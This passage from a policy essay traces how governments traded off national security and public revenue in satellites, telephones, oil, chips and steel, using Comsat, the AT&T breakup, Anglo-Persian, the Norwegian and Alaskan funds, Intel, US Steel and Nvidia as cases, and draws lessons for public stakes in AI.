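The opponents' amendments did much worse, as these roll calls from the congressional-vote database Voteview show. Tabling an amendment kills it without a vote on the proposal itself.

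| Date in August 1962 | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Gore: the State Department conducts or supervises foreign agreements | Lost, 19 to 56 |
| 15 | Morse: a government agency owns the satellite system | Tabled, 73 to 13 |
| 15 | Kefauver: telephone companies may not count certain Comsat securities when setting their rates | Tabled, 72 to 14 |
| 16 | Kefauver: create a Space Communications Commission | Tabled, 64 to 11 |

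Kefauver's amendment on rates would have protected telephone customers. Regulators let a telephone company earn a set return on the money it invests in its service. Suppose AT&T bought $50 million of Comsat's non-voting securities and regulators allowed it a 7 percent return on them. Its customers could then have to pay $3.5 million a year toward that return, even if Comsat earned nothing.

On August 27, the House accepted the Senate's version by 372 votes to 10, and Kennedy signed the Communications Satellite Act four days later. It divided control of Comsat as follows:

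| Group | Voting shares | Seats on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Approved communications companies | Up to half | 6 |
| Other investors | The rest | 6 |
| The president's appointees, confirmed by the Senate | None | 3 |

News reports called the second group "the public," but its members were private investors. Comsat raised $200 million in 1964 by selling its first shares at $20 each. AT&T bought about 29 percent of the company. Citizens who bought no shares had no stake in it, and the government received no stock in return for its spending on rockets. The public kept some oversight through the president, who appointed three directors and had to report regularly to Congress on the system. Kennedy sent such a report in January 1963, according to the Congressional Record (1963).

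The defeat of public ownership is weak evidence that national security was the cause. The argument about Soviet competition may have won the few votes needed for cloture. But only 13 senators voted to keep Morse's proposal for a government agency alive, which suggests that most would have preferred a private company anyway. Nobody showed that a public agency would have been slower. The armed forces did not need Comsat to be private, and in 1964 the Defense Department gave up on sharing Comsat's satellites and went ahead with its own system.

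### The breakup the Pentagon opposed in 1981

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in November 1974, this time also accusing it of keeping competitors out of long-distance service. One competitor, MCI, could reach most customers only through AT&T's local networks. *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* (1983), by Colonel George Bolling, an Army communications officer, quotes an interview in which MCI complained that its callers had to dial 22 digits.

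The trial had just begun when President Reagan took office in January 1981. In February, his defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, told the Justice Department that the command of American nuclear forces depended on AT&T's network. In April, Weinberger's deputy asked the department to drop the case.

The attorney general and his deputy had past ties to AT&T and could not take part, so William Baxter, the head of the antitrust division, had to decide whether to continue the suit. Baxter promised to take the military's concerns seriously, but said he would "litigate it to the eyeballs." Reagan could have ordered the department to drop the suit, but never did.

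The Defense Department set out its evidence in a study dated June 30. Bell engineers designed, ran and repaired the network from end to end, and the department predicted that separate companies would plan together less and respond more slowly in an emergency. It expected the effect to be serious in the short term and "lethal" in the long term, and maintained that no contract could make up for the loss.

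At a hearing in August, Greene examined where the study had come from. AT&T employees had not written it, but they had met at least three times with the people who did and given them a box of materials. The department had relied almost entirely on AT&T for the technical parts, and nobody at the agency that prepared the study seemed to have the skills to check them. AT&T was the only private company to review the draft, and it received a finished copy about a week before the Justice Department did.

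Greene admitted the study as evidence because the department had held the same views since at least 1956 and would have expressed them without AT&T's help. But he gave it less weight than he would have given independent work. AT&T's technical claims may well have been correct, but the military knew too little about the network to show that they were. Supporters of public AI want the government to have its own experts partly to avoid this kind of dependence.

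Testimony at the trial also weakened the military's case. Former defense officials called by AT&T said that the armed forces increasingly relied on their own systems or on other suppliers.

### Why AT&T agreed to the breakup

Greene never had to rule on whether AT&T had broken the law. On January 8, 1982, with the trial nearly over, AT&T agreed to give up its 22 local telephone companies. They held about three-quarters of its assets, worth approximately $115 billion, according to American Heritage's *Breaking the Connection*.

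Peter Temin and Louis Galambos explain the breakup as a combination of private and public interests in *The Fall of the Bell System*, a history of how AT&T made its decisions. AT&T had good reason to settle, because Congress was considering laws that might have been worse for it than Baxter's offer. Charles Brown, AT&T's chairman, later said in an interview published by Columbia Business School that "each solution got worse" as Congress worked on it. He also doubted that giving up Western Electric instead would have satisfied the government for long. The settlement also freed AT&T from the 1956 limits on its business, so it could enter the computer industry.

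AT&T also kept Western Electric and Bell Laboratories, so the breakup left in place the weapons work that Wilson had defended in 1953. In 1981 the military objected instead to splitting up the combined local and long-distance network. Once AT&T agreed to the split, the Defense Department no longer had the company's support for keeping the network together.

### How the military's needs were met

The settlement required the local companies to provide a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. In April 1982, the Defense Department complained that the settlement did not specify who would pay for this office, what resources it would have, or whether it could give the companies orders. Greene considered these concerns legitimate and expected AT&T's reorganization plan to address them. But he rejected the department's request to give AT&T a part in running the office, because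 the purpose of the breakup was to separate AT&T from the local companies.

Greene also refused to leave enforcement of the settlement to the government alone, because he said the dealings of the 1950s did "not instill confidence" that the departments had acted only in the public interest. Wilson's borrowed letter thus helped justify closer supervision of AT&T almost thirty years later.

The seven regional companies that took over local service placed the contact office in Bellcore, a research company they owned together. In 1984, the government and the industry also opened a national coordinating center, where officials and company staff could work together to restore service after a disaster. These arrangements replaced some of what the Bell System had done, but Bolling still expected the Defense Department to need more staff to plan and manage its communications. He also thought that a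 competitive market might eventually supply better equipment.

The case counts as a win for the distributive goal, with some harm to the strategic one. The military no longer had a single supplier that could manage a call from end to end, but it received a substitute for the services it considered most important. The harm was smaller than the military's study had predicted, and much smaller than it would have been if the government had also split up Bell Laboratories.

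The gains to the public were uneven. AT&T had long argued that its high charges for long-distance calls and business service kept local and rural service cheap, as the Federal Judicial Center explains. A congressional lawyer whom Bolling quotes estimated that long-distance revenue saved each local subscriber $5 to $7 a month. Competition made this subsidy hard to maintain. Interstate long-distance prices fell by roughly 30 percent during the rest of the 1980s, but part of this cut only moved costs to local bills. By 1989 regulators had let local companies add a federal charge of up to $3.50 a month for households.

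A household that paid the full charge spent an extra $42 a year and came out ahead only if it had been spending more than about $140 a year on interstate calls. People who mostly made local calls could end up paying more.

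## Oil: state ownership for naval supply and for public income

The oil industry shows how a government behaves once it owns part of a company it needs for defense, which the satellite dispute can't show because the American government took no shares in Comsat. In 1914 Britain bought a majority of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, which later became BP, to fuel its navy. Norway founded a state oil company in 1972, mainly so that Norwegians would profit from their own oil. Alaska has saved part of its oil royalties since 1977 without owning an oil company.

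### The navy's oil company

By 1914 the Royal Navy had built, begun or adapted nearly 250 ships to run partly or wholly on oil, but Britain produced very little oil. On June 17, Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, argued that the government should buy a stake in Anglo-Persian. Hansard's *House of Commons* (1914), the official record of the debate, records his complaint that the navy was paying more than twice as much for oil as it had a few years before. He blamed the "oil trusts", above all Standard Oil and Royal Dutch Shell, and expected Shell to absorb Anglo-Persian if the government did nothing.

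Churchill thought that in wartime a country willing to pay any price, with a fleet to protect the tankers, could always get oil. The government's official paper put more weight on emergencies. It gave "purely naval" grounds for the purchase and stressed the need for direct control of part of the supply, according to Papers Past's *Oil for British Navy*, a newspaper report from the time.

The government agreed to invest £2.2 million in the company. The Spectator (1914) lists £2 million in ordinary shares, £1,000 in preference shares and £199,000 in debentures (a kind of loan). This gave the government a majority of only 2,000 votes. The company was to spend the £2 million on pipelines, refineries and other development, not on buying out existing shareholders. The debenture money was to repay loans, including one from its parent company, Burma Oil.

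Two government directors could veto any decision of the board. The government promised to use the veto only on general policy, and with due regard for the company's financial and commercial interests. A separate supply contract was to run for more than 20 years, and its quantities and prices were secret. Churchill revealed only that it covered less than half of the navy's needs and that prices would move on a sliding scale linked to profits. If other suppliers charged too much, the navy could buy more from Persia.

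The House of Commons approved the money by 254 votes to 18. George Lloyd, a member who knew the region, supported an independent oil supply but asked who would defend wells in a part of Persia that no government controlled. He thought the job would fall to the Indian army, which was already stretched. Churchill had argued earlier that the navy had large reserves and other suppliers, so losing the Persian field would only mean paying more for oil.

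### Cheap fuel or dividends?

The British state was now both the company's largest owner and its main customer. If it overpaid for oil, it recovered only part of the money through profits, because it shared them with Persia and the private shareholders. Churchill nevertheless told Parliament that the state's dual role didn't matter, because "whatever we lose in price we gain in profits." Suppose the company overcharged the navy by £100. Persia was entitled to 16 percent of the net profits, or £16. If the Treasury received half of the remaining £84, it got back £42, and the state was £58 poorer. By the same arithmetic, a £100 discount left the state £58 better off, at the expense of Persia and the private shareholders.

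The government therefore had good reason to prefer cheap fuel to dividends on the navy's own purchases, and it seems to have acted accordingly. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Persian Oil Company* reports that the navy bought its oil at substantially reduced prices. The government could simply profit from sales to everyone else. By December 1937 it had received almost £16 million in dividends and interest (Hansard, 1937), more than seven times its original investment, although it had since added to its holding. The money went into the general budget, so the British public benefited as taxpayers.

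The promise of commercial freedom later limited how the government could use its stake for national security. During the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Prime Minister Edward Heath asked BP and Shell to supply Britain ahead of their other customers. The government owned almost half of BP, but the company's chairman, Eric Drake, feared that other countries would retaliate against BP. He refused to favor Britain unless Heath put the order in writing, which Heath did not do. A government that wants priority from an AI developer in an emergency would likewise need a contract or a law, because shares alone may not provide it.

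### Iran's claim on the same company

Persia (now Iran) owned the oil, and a concession that the shah had granted in 1901 entitled it to 16 percent of the company's profits. But it could not control how the company calculated them. The payments varied widely. *The Anglo-Persian Oil Dispute 1932-33* (Beck, 1974) gives a royalty of £1,437,000 for 1929 and only £306,872 for 1931, after the Great Depression had cut the company's profits. By then Persia was receiving considerably less than the company paid in British tax, according to *Britain and the Abadan Crisis, 1950-51*.

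Persia canceled the concession in November 1932. Until then, the British government had kept its promise about commercial matters by staying out of the royalty talks, which satisfied the company. After the cancellation, it took the dispute to the League of Nations, and Persia and the company agreed on a new concession in 1933. The terms were four shillings for each ton of oil, 20 percent of the dividends paid to ordinary shareholders (above a threshold), and at least £750,000 a year (Abdelrehim and Toms 2017, *The Obsolescing Bargain Model and Oil*).

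These terms protected Iran from another slump but tied part of its income to decisions made in London. Each extra pound of British tax left the company a pound less to pay in dividends, so a tax increase of £100 could cost Iran up to £20. Abdelrehim and Toms found that British tax increases after 1945 gave Britain a much larger share of the profits, at the expense of both Iran and private shareholders. In 1948 the chancellor, Stafford Cripps, tried to control inflation at home by asking British companies to limit their dividends, which also held down Iran's income.

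The company's profits rose from £7.3 million in 1941 to about £83.6 million in 1950. Iran received roughly £16 million for 1950, and the British government collected more than twice that in tax, on top of its dividends.

### Nationalization and the coup

In 1949 the company, by then called Anglo-Iranian, offered to raise the royalty from four to six shillings a ton, but Iran's parliament would not approve the deal. In December 1950, American companies agreed to split their profits equally with Saudi Arabia, which made the British offer look poor. Parliament voted to nationalize the industry in the spring of 1951, and Mohammed Mosaddeq, who had led the campaign, became prime minister.

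In June the company proposed to give up formal ownership of its Iranian assets. It would transfer them to a national oil company, which would let a new Anglo-Iranian subsidiary use them, according to The Mossadegh Project's *Blind To the Needs of Their Country*. Iran wanted all the proceeds from its oil, less expenses.

The British government considered sending troops, as *A Splutter of Musketry* describes, but decided against it and withdrew the last British staff in October. Britain thus lost its largest overseas asset, the refinery at Abadan. A secret official study later blamed complacency in the company and the government, poor American support, and the loss of India, which had left Britain unable to project military power in the region. *What the Butler saw* (2022), by the British foreign ministry's FCDO Historians, summarizes the study's findings.

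Britain and the big oil companies then refused to let Iran sell its oil. *Oil and the US Decision to Overthrow Mosaddeq* (Brew, 2024) reports that exports fell from more than 600,000 barrels a day to nothing by the end of 1951. Oil had provided about a third of the government's budget and three-quarters of its foreign currency.

The talks finally failed over compensation. Mosaddeq offered to pay for the physical facilities, which were worth about $30 million. Britain also wanted the profits the company would have earned over the rest of the concession. American officials thought these profits could exceed $1 billion. On August 19, 1953, Iranian army officers and other opponents of Mosaddeq overthrew him with American and British support. The new government signed an agreement with a consortium of Western companies in 1954.

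| | Before nationalization | Under the 1954 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's income | Royalty per ton and a share of dividends | Half of the consortium's profits |
| Ownership of the industry | Anglo-Iranian | Iran, in name |
| Control of production | Anglo-Iranian | The consortium |
| Anglo-Iranian's share | All of the concession | 40 percent |
| American companies' share | None | 40 percent |

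### Strategy, profit or both?

Britain's strategic and financial interests were aligned. Abadan supplied the armed forces, and the company brought the state tax revenue and scarce foreign currency. In 1945 most of the company's Iranian output went to British and American forces in the East and only about 1 percent went to Britain, according to a minister's statement to Parliament recorded in Hansard (1946).

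American motives are harder to separate. Officials feared that without oil income, Iran would become unstable and communists would take over. If that had been their only concern, they could have lent Mosaddeq money or helped him sell oil. The Eisenhower administration refused to give direct aid without an oil settlement, and in early 1953 officials worried that Iran might break the embargo on its own. Brew explains that they wanted to keep Western companies in control of the international oil trade, because a successful nationalization in Iran could encourage other countries to do the same.

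The most convincing explanation is that officials acted to protect Western control of oil, which they regarded as a strategic interest in itself, rather than mainly to enrich the oil companies. American policymakers generally treated company profits as secondary to a steady flow of oil to Europe and Japan, and the American companies hesitated to join the consortium. The US government also made Anglo-Iranian give up its monopoly because it thought Iranians would not tolerate a return to the old arrangement. Protecting Western control still protected the companies' profits, whether or not officials cared about shareholders.

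Public income for Iran meant less revenue and less secure oil for Britain. Iran obtained a much larger share of the money, but it lost the control over production that Mosaddeq had wanted, and his government fell. Officials in London and Washington had little reason to count Iran's income as a public benefit, because Iranians had no vote in either country.

A public fund for AI could raise a similar problem. If it paid only Americans, foreign customers would contribute to its income but receive none of the payments. Their governments could not seize a model that runs on computers in the United States, but they could tax its sales or support a competitor.

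### Norway's company and fund

Unlike Iran, Norway had undisputed power to tax the oil companies and enough political strength to set its own terms. It founded Statoil, now Equinor, as a wholly state-owned company in 1972, three years after a very large field was discovered in the North Sea. At first, the state took at least half of each new license. In 1985 it moved much of Statoil's share of the fields into direct state ownership, partly because politicians feared the company was becoming too rich and powerful.

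The state still collects oil money from taxes, its direct share of the fields, and Equinor's dividends. All of it goes into the Government Pension Fund Global, which parliament created in 1990. The government then withdraws enough to cover the gap between its spending and its other income. For example, if the state collects 700 billion kroner from oil and has a gap of 500 billion, the fund grows by 200 billion before investment returns.

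The finance ministry sets the fund's overall strategy, and a branch of the central bank chooses the investments. Since 2017, governments have aimed to spend no more than about 3 percent of the fund each year, which is its expected return after inflation. They may spend more in a recession and should spend less in a boom. The fund pays for roughly a quarter of Norway's national budget and sends no checks to individual citizens.

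### Alaska's fund and dividend

Alaska, which OpenAI's chief executive reportedly took as a model for his proposed AI fund, chose a more direct method. Voters amended the state constitution in 1976 so that at least a quarter of oil royalties and certain other mineral income would go into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state may invest this money, but politicians can spend only the investment earnings.

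| | Norway | Alaska |
|---|---|---|
| Money paid in | All the state's net oil income | At least a quarter of mineral royalties |
| Manager | Central bank | State corporation with six trustees |
| Yearly limit | Guideline of about 3 percent | 5 percent of a five-year average value |
| Value in late 2025 | More than $2 trillion | More than $80 billion |
| Value per resident | More than $350,000 | More than $100,000 |
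| What people receive | Public services and lower taxes | Public services and a yearly payment |

Alaska's dividend began in 1982 with a payment of $1,000 to each eligible resident. State law sets a formula for the amount, but the governor cut the payment in 2016 to save money, and in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the legislature decides the amount each year. Residents received $1,000 in 2025, when the formula would have given them more than $3,500. Most of the money withdrawn from the fund each year now pays for schools, roads and other state services, so the main threat to the dividend has come from the state's ordinary budget.

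Alaskans kept the savings partly because the state constitution protects that money, but an ordinary majority can reduce the dividend. An ordinary majority could also reduce the payments promised under the Sanders bill.

### Have security demands tested these funds?

Norway first came under serious pressure in the early 1980s, when Western Europe was planning to buy much more Soviet gas through a new pipeline. The Reagan administration feared that this would make its allies dependent on Moscow, and urged Norway to develop its huge Troll gas field as an alternative. Norway insisted that buyers pay enough to cover the cost of a difficult deep-water project. European companies signed contracts in 1986, and deliveries from Troll began in 1996, long after the Soviet pipeline had opened. Norway never had to choose between helping its allies and earning money, because selling them gas did both.

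The two goals came closer to conflicting in 2022. Russia cut its gas deliveries to Europe after invading Ukraine, and prices soared. Norway increased production, which again served both goals. The state's net income from oil and gas rose from about 290 billion kroner in 2021 to almost 1.3 trillion in 2022.

However, allies also wanted cheaper gas, and Poland's prime minister said Norway should share its excess profits, especially with Ukraine. A lower price would have helped European governments maintain public support for Ukraine, but Norway opposed a price cap and kept the income. In that narrow sense, public income took priority over an allied strategic interest. Norway gave up little of its own security, and it later used some of its wealth to help Ukraine, budgeting 85 billion kroner in 2025 while staying within the 3 percent guideline.

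In 2022 the government also ordered the fund to sell its Russian investments. They had made up only about 0.2 percent of the fund before the war, and trading restrictions prevented a quick sale, so the order cost Norwegians very little.

In Alaska, an energy-security rule reduced the public's income. After the Arab oil embargo, Congress approved the trans-Alaska pipeline in 1973 but effectively barred companies from exporting the oil it carried. Some tankers had to take the oil to the Gulf Coast instead of to closer buyers in Asia. The longer trips lowered the state's royalties, which were calculated on the price of the oil minus the cost of transport.

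Congress lifted the ban in 1995, and its auditors later estimated that this had raised the price of Alaskan oil by about $1 a barrel or slightly more. If the difference was also $1 in 1988, when Alaska produced about 2 million barrels a day, the ban reduced the value of that year's oil by $730 million. A one-eighth royalty on that amount would have been about $91 million. The Permanent Fund's quarter of the royalty would have been about $23 million, or roughly $40 per resident.

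The two goals conflicted, and the strategic one took priority for 22 years. The ban lasted partly for security reasons and partly because American shipping companies and maritime unions defended it. They would have lost business if the oil had gone to Asia, because federal law reserved shipments between American ports for American ships.

The Alaskan and Norwegian funds are strong evidence that a government can collect money from a valuable industry and share it for decades, but they do not show that such sharing would survive a severe conflict with national security. The export ban only lowered the price of Alaska's oil, and in the European gas disputes Norway's allies wanted it to sell more. An order to withdraw an AI model, however, could stop the sales meant to fund the public's share.

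## Chips, steel and Chinese platforms: government bargains since 2020

Norway and Alaska sold their oil mostly to friendly countries, so they rarely had to refuse a buyer for security reasons. Sellers of advanced chips have a harder problem because one of their largest possible markets is China, the country the United States most wants to keep from getting those chips. Since 2022 the US government has paid chipmakers to build factories, taken shares in one of them, and charged another for permission to sell to China. China's government pressed its technology companies to share their wealth, then sought their help in competing with the United States.

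### Conditions on the CHIPS grants

The United States made about 37 percent of the world's chips in 1990 but only about 12 percent by 2020. Taiwan made most of the advanced ones, so a Chinese blockade or invasion could have cut off the supply to American arms makers and data centers. Congress responded in August 2022 with the CHIPS and Science Act. It gave the Commerce Department $39 billion for grants and other incentives to chipmakers, according to The Daily Wire, and barred recipients from substantially expanding advanced chip production in China for ten years.

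The department added conditions of its own in February 2023. Any company that wanted more than $150 million had to plan affordable childcare for its factory and construction workers. It also had to share with the government any profits far above its own forecast, up to 75 percent of its grant. A company with a $2 billion grant might have paid back $1.5 billion, but it would have owed nothing if the factory performed as expected. Senator Bernie Sanders had wanted more, and he voted against the bill because it gave taxpayers no shares in the companies, according to the CFR podcast.

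The columnist Ezra Klein argued in April 2023 that the government was adding too many other goals to an already difficult project, a habit he called "everything-bagel liberalism." Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo replied that the industry would not find enough workers unless more women took these jobs, for which they needed childcare. If she was right, the childcare condition served both goals.

The best-known factory delays had other causes. The Taiwanese company TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021, before the conditions existed, and blamed a shortage of skilled workers when it postponed the factory from 2024 to 2025. Intel, which lost $16.6 billion in one quarter of 2024, put off its Ohio factory from 2025 to 2030 or 2031 because it was short of money and customers. Childcare is also a small expense for chipmakers, since even $15 million a year would be less than 0.1 percent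 of the cost of a $20 billion factory.

Critics have a better case that the conditions delayed the grants themselves. The department did not complete its first multibillion-dollar award until November 2024, 27 months after the law passed. Bargaining over the conditions probably took some of that time, as did the department's checks on each company's finances and the federal environmental reviews, from which Congress exempted many of the factories in October 2024. It is hard to say how much each contributed.

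### Intel exchanges grants for shares

Intel won the largest award. *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026), a lawsuit by an Intel shareholder, describes up to $7.8 billion for commercial factories in four states and up to $3 billion for the Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for defense and intelligence agencies. The Commerce Department paid Intel as it reached construction milestones. By June 2025, Intel had received $2.2 billion and had earned and requested another $850 million.

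On August 7, 2025, President Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to China. The two met at the White House four days later. Later that month a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation," according to court documents that Stan (2026) describes in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*. Intel's board thought the proposed terms unattractive but approved a deal on August 22. The government released $8.9 billion in grants Intel had already won and received 433.3 million new shares, about 10 percent of the company.

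The deal also canceled the profit-sharing and repayment terms attached to the first $2.2 billion, as Roytburg (2026) found in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*. Profit sharing on the full commercial award could have brought the government at most about $5.9 billion, and only if the factories did much better than expected. The shares have been worth far more. But the repayment terms had a strategic purpose, since they let the government reclaim its money if Intel did not finish the factories. The government instead got a warrant, a right to buy roughly another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its manufacturing business within five years.

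The value of the government's shares has swung widely. The June and November figures below are from Phillips (2026), *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, and the July figure is from Roytburg.

| Date | Value of the shares | Gain over $8.9 billion | Gain per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $8.9 billion | None | None |
| June 22, 2026 | $61 billion | $52.1 billion | $152 |
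| Late July 2026 | $42 billion | $33.1 billion | $97 |
| Early November 2026 | $24 billion | $15.1 billion | $44 |

The public appears to have received no cash from any of this. Intel suspended its dividend in 2024, and the government still held all 433.3 million shares in November. About a third of them were in escrow in July, to be released as Intel meets its Secure Enclave milestones. The federal budget also omits the paper gain, because budget rules count a share purchase as spending and have almost no way to recognize a rise in value.

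Still, the original grants would have given the Treasury no shares, so compared with them the whole $24 billion is a gain. Part of it came from the government's help. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly asked Apple's Tim Cook, Elon Musk and others to consider Intel when they next needed chips, according to the CFR podcast. Intel's shares peaked in June 2026 after Trump announced that Apple would work with the company. If customers chose Intel to please the administration, some of the public's gain may have come at their expense, through higher prices or worse chips.

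Workers did not benefit. In 2024 the Commerce Department predicted that Intel's projects would create more than 30,000 jobs. Fortune (2025) reported that, before the government took its stake, Tan was planning to cut Intel to about 75,000 workers by the end of 2025, a quarter fewer than a year earlier. The CFR podcast's hosts estimated in July 2026 that Intel had shed about 15 percent of its workforce since the deal. The government apparently did not try to stop the cuts.

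General Motors had the opposite result. The government lost more than $10 billion of the nearly $50 billion it put into the carmaker during the financial crisis, but the rescue preserved many jobs. The strategic purpose of the Intel deal was the company's recovery, and Intel's cuts may have been necessary for that.

### Thirty deals and a lawsuit

Intel accounts for a third of the $26.7 billion that the Council on Foreign Relations had counted by July 2026. Of the thirty deals in CFR's *Washington’s Growing Portfolio*, the Commerce Department made seventeen, the Defense Department seven, the government's development bank six and the Energy Department two. (These add up to more than thirty, presumably because some deals involved two agencies.)

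Some deals commit the government to much more than buying shares. The Pentagon invested $400 million in MP Materials, which mines rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets. According to Iqbal, it also lent the company $150 million and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. If Chinese competitors push the market price below that minimum, taxpayers pay the difference. The deal's main purpose is to secure the supply of rare earths, and any profit on the shares would be secondary.

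Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, called the Intel stake "a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund." But the government has not built the institutions such a fund would need. Roytburg found no single official list of the holdings, and only the development bank had clear legal authority to own shares, under a 2018 law written for projects abroad. When Congress approved the bank rescues of 2008, it created a special inspector general and an oversight panel to monitor the spending.

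Richard Paisner, the shareholder who sued, argues that no law lets the government acquire shares in Intel. He points out that the CHIPS Act contains nothing about ownership, and accuses the directors of giving away about $11 billion in stock under threat. He wants the court to cancel the shares. Lutnick has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that federal law authorized the deal and that the deal matters to the defense industry (Rami and Griffin, 2026, *Trump backlash adds new risks to the stocks the government owns*). Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won the immediate release of the grants.

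The government's strongest argument may be that Intel agreed to the deal. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* contrasts these deals with President Truman's 1952 seizure of the steel mills, which the owners opposed and the Supreme Court struck down. But consent does not give an agency a power that Congress withheld, and the lawyer's warning raises doubts about how freely Intel consented. The federal court in Delaware has scheduled a hearing for December 10, 2026. If Paisner wins, the public could lose the Intel shares, and the department's holdings in companies such as IBM and GlobalFoundries would also be in doubt.

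### The golden share in US Steel

In January 2025, President Biden blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying US Steel, citing national security. President Trump allowed the $14.9 billion purchase that June only after the companies gave the government a golden share. The share lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, reducing the promised $11 billion investment, sending production or jobs abroad, and closing plants within agreed periods.

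The first test came within three months, when US Steel told workers in Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop processing steel slabs there in November, though it planned to keep paying the roughly 800 employees. Lutnick reportedly warned the company's chief executive that Trump would use his veto, and the company dropped the plan. In December it announced that it would also restart a blast furnace at the plant, citing customer demand.

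The government had justified the share as protection for a strategic industry, but keeping Granite City open did little for defense. The plant was rolling slabs from US Steel's other American mills, so closing it would not have ended the country's ability to make raw steel. Keeping it open mainly benefited the workers and their town, as in the French and German disputes over Renault and Airbus. Nippon Steel's shareholders bore most of the cost, and steel buyers may have borne some. Protecting the jobs did not collide with national security, since the government gave up nothing strategic to do it.

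The government's single share in US Steel, which carried no claim on profits, thus did more for workers than its 10% stake in Intel, because the government had negotiated a veto over plant closures at US Steel. At Intel, it had agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

### Nvidia pays to sell to China

Nvidia's sales to China are the strongest evidence against the claim that security always prevails. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China to limit the computing power of Chinese companies and the Chinese military. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that met the limits. The Trump administration barred one of these, the H20, in April 2025, but relented that summer. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the U.S. government 15 percent of their revenue from selling such chips to China.

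The next bargain covered the H200, a much more powerful chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress on December 1, 2026, that Trump had asked for 50 percent of China sales, Huang had suggested 15, and Trump had settled on 25 (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the bargain | August 2025 | December 2025 |
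| Government's share | 15 percent of revenue | 25 percent |
| Method | No published rule at first | Tariff on chips passing through the US |
| Nvidia's sales | About $50 million in the next quarter | $2.4 billion in August to October 2026 |

Both bargains had legal problems. The Constitution forbids taxes on goods exported from any state, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids charging a fee for considering a license application. For the H200, the administration therefore charged a 25 percent import tariff. Presidents may impose tariffs on imports that threaten national security. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia had to bring them into the United States, where they incurred the tariff, before sending them on to China. Opponents can argue that this tariff was effectively an export charge, because the chips entered the country only so that the government could collect it.

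A court may never decide the question. Nvidia has the clearest right to sue, but it has little reason to do so because it could lose the licenses if it won. Huang told the lawmakers that access to China was "a big gift for us."

### Did revenue win over security?

Critics from both parties thought the government had waived a security control in exchange for money. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said in 2025 that "we shouldn't be gambling with our national security to raise revenue." The haggling over the fee supports him, because a fee of 25 or 50 percent does not make a chip less useful to the Chinese military. An official who cared only about security would have refused the sale or allowed it without a fee.

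Revenue seems to have been one of several reasons for the sales, and perhaps not the most important. Huang and some officials also saw a strategic reason to sell, believing that Chinese developers who relied on American chips would be slower to build up domestic suppliers such as Huawei. Diplomacy mattered too, because Trump approved the H200 sales after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping. The administration continued to withhold Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, though Huang said the company would pay 25 percent on those as well if asked.

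The bargain still meets the test for a collision. The government partly relaxed its limits on China's access to chips, and in return the Treasury and Nvidia received income. By November 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the export of almost 580,000 H200s. The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that export controls head Jeffrey Kessler pressed his staff to speed up the approvals.

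The public earned very little for this concession. A 25 percent charge on $2.4 billion of sales would bring in $600 million, or about $1.75 per American, with the money going into the general budget. Nvidia's shareholders had much more to gain, since the company kept the other 75 percent before costs. If Nvidia sold China $100 billion of chips a year, which Huang thinks is possible, the government would receive $25 billion a year, or about $73 per person. That much revenue would give officials a reason to keep the sales going.

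China did more than the United States to limit the sales. It restricted H200 imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and by November about 600,000 of the chips were in storage in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On November 17, Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume. Washington had issued new export rules the day before, and the company formed a board committee on national security and export controls the same day, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

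The US government can influence Nvidia without owning any of it. Huang resigned in mid-November after reports about his personal life raised security concerns. Orton (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* that the board reinstated him on November 23, after hearing from senior officials and a day after Trump publicly urged it to. Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, and that Nvidia should continue investigating its own compliance with export controls. In early December he confirmed that he had considered a government stake in Nvidia, which would give the public a claim on future sales to China on top of the 25 percent.

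### China's platform companies and "common prosperity"

China's leaders had more power over their technology companies than Trump had over Nvidia, and they used it more harshly. In November 2020, regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's public share sale two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have raised more than $34 billion, which would have been a world record at the time. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had just criticized financial regulators in a speech. In April 2021, the competition authority fined Ma's other company, Alibaba, 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for forcing merchants to sell only on its platform.

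That August, Xi called for "common prosperity" and urged rich people and companies to give more back to society. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, pledged another 50 billion yuan the next day, doubling its April pledge. Alibaba soon pledged 100 billion yuan by 2025. Together they had promised about $31 billion, or roughly $22 for each person in China.

Citizens had no claim on this money. The companies decided how to spend it, and much of Alibaba's plan resembled ordinary business investment, such as developing technology and helping small companies sell abroad. The plan also included better insurance for delivery drivers and other gig workers, and a development fund of 20 billion yuan. The Alibaba case gave merchants a more definite benefit, the freedom to sell on competing platforms too.

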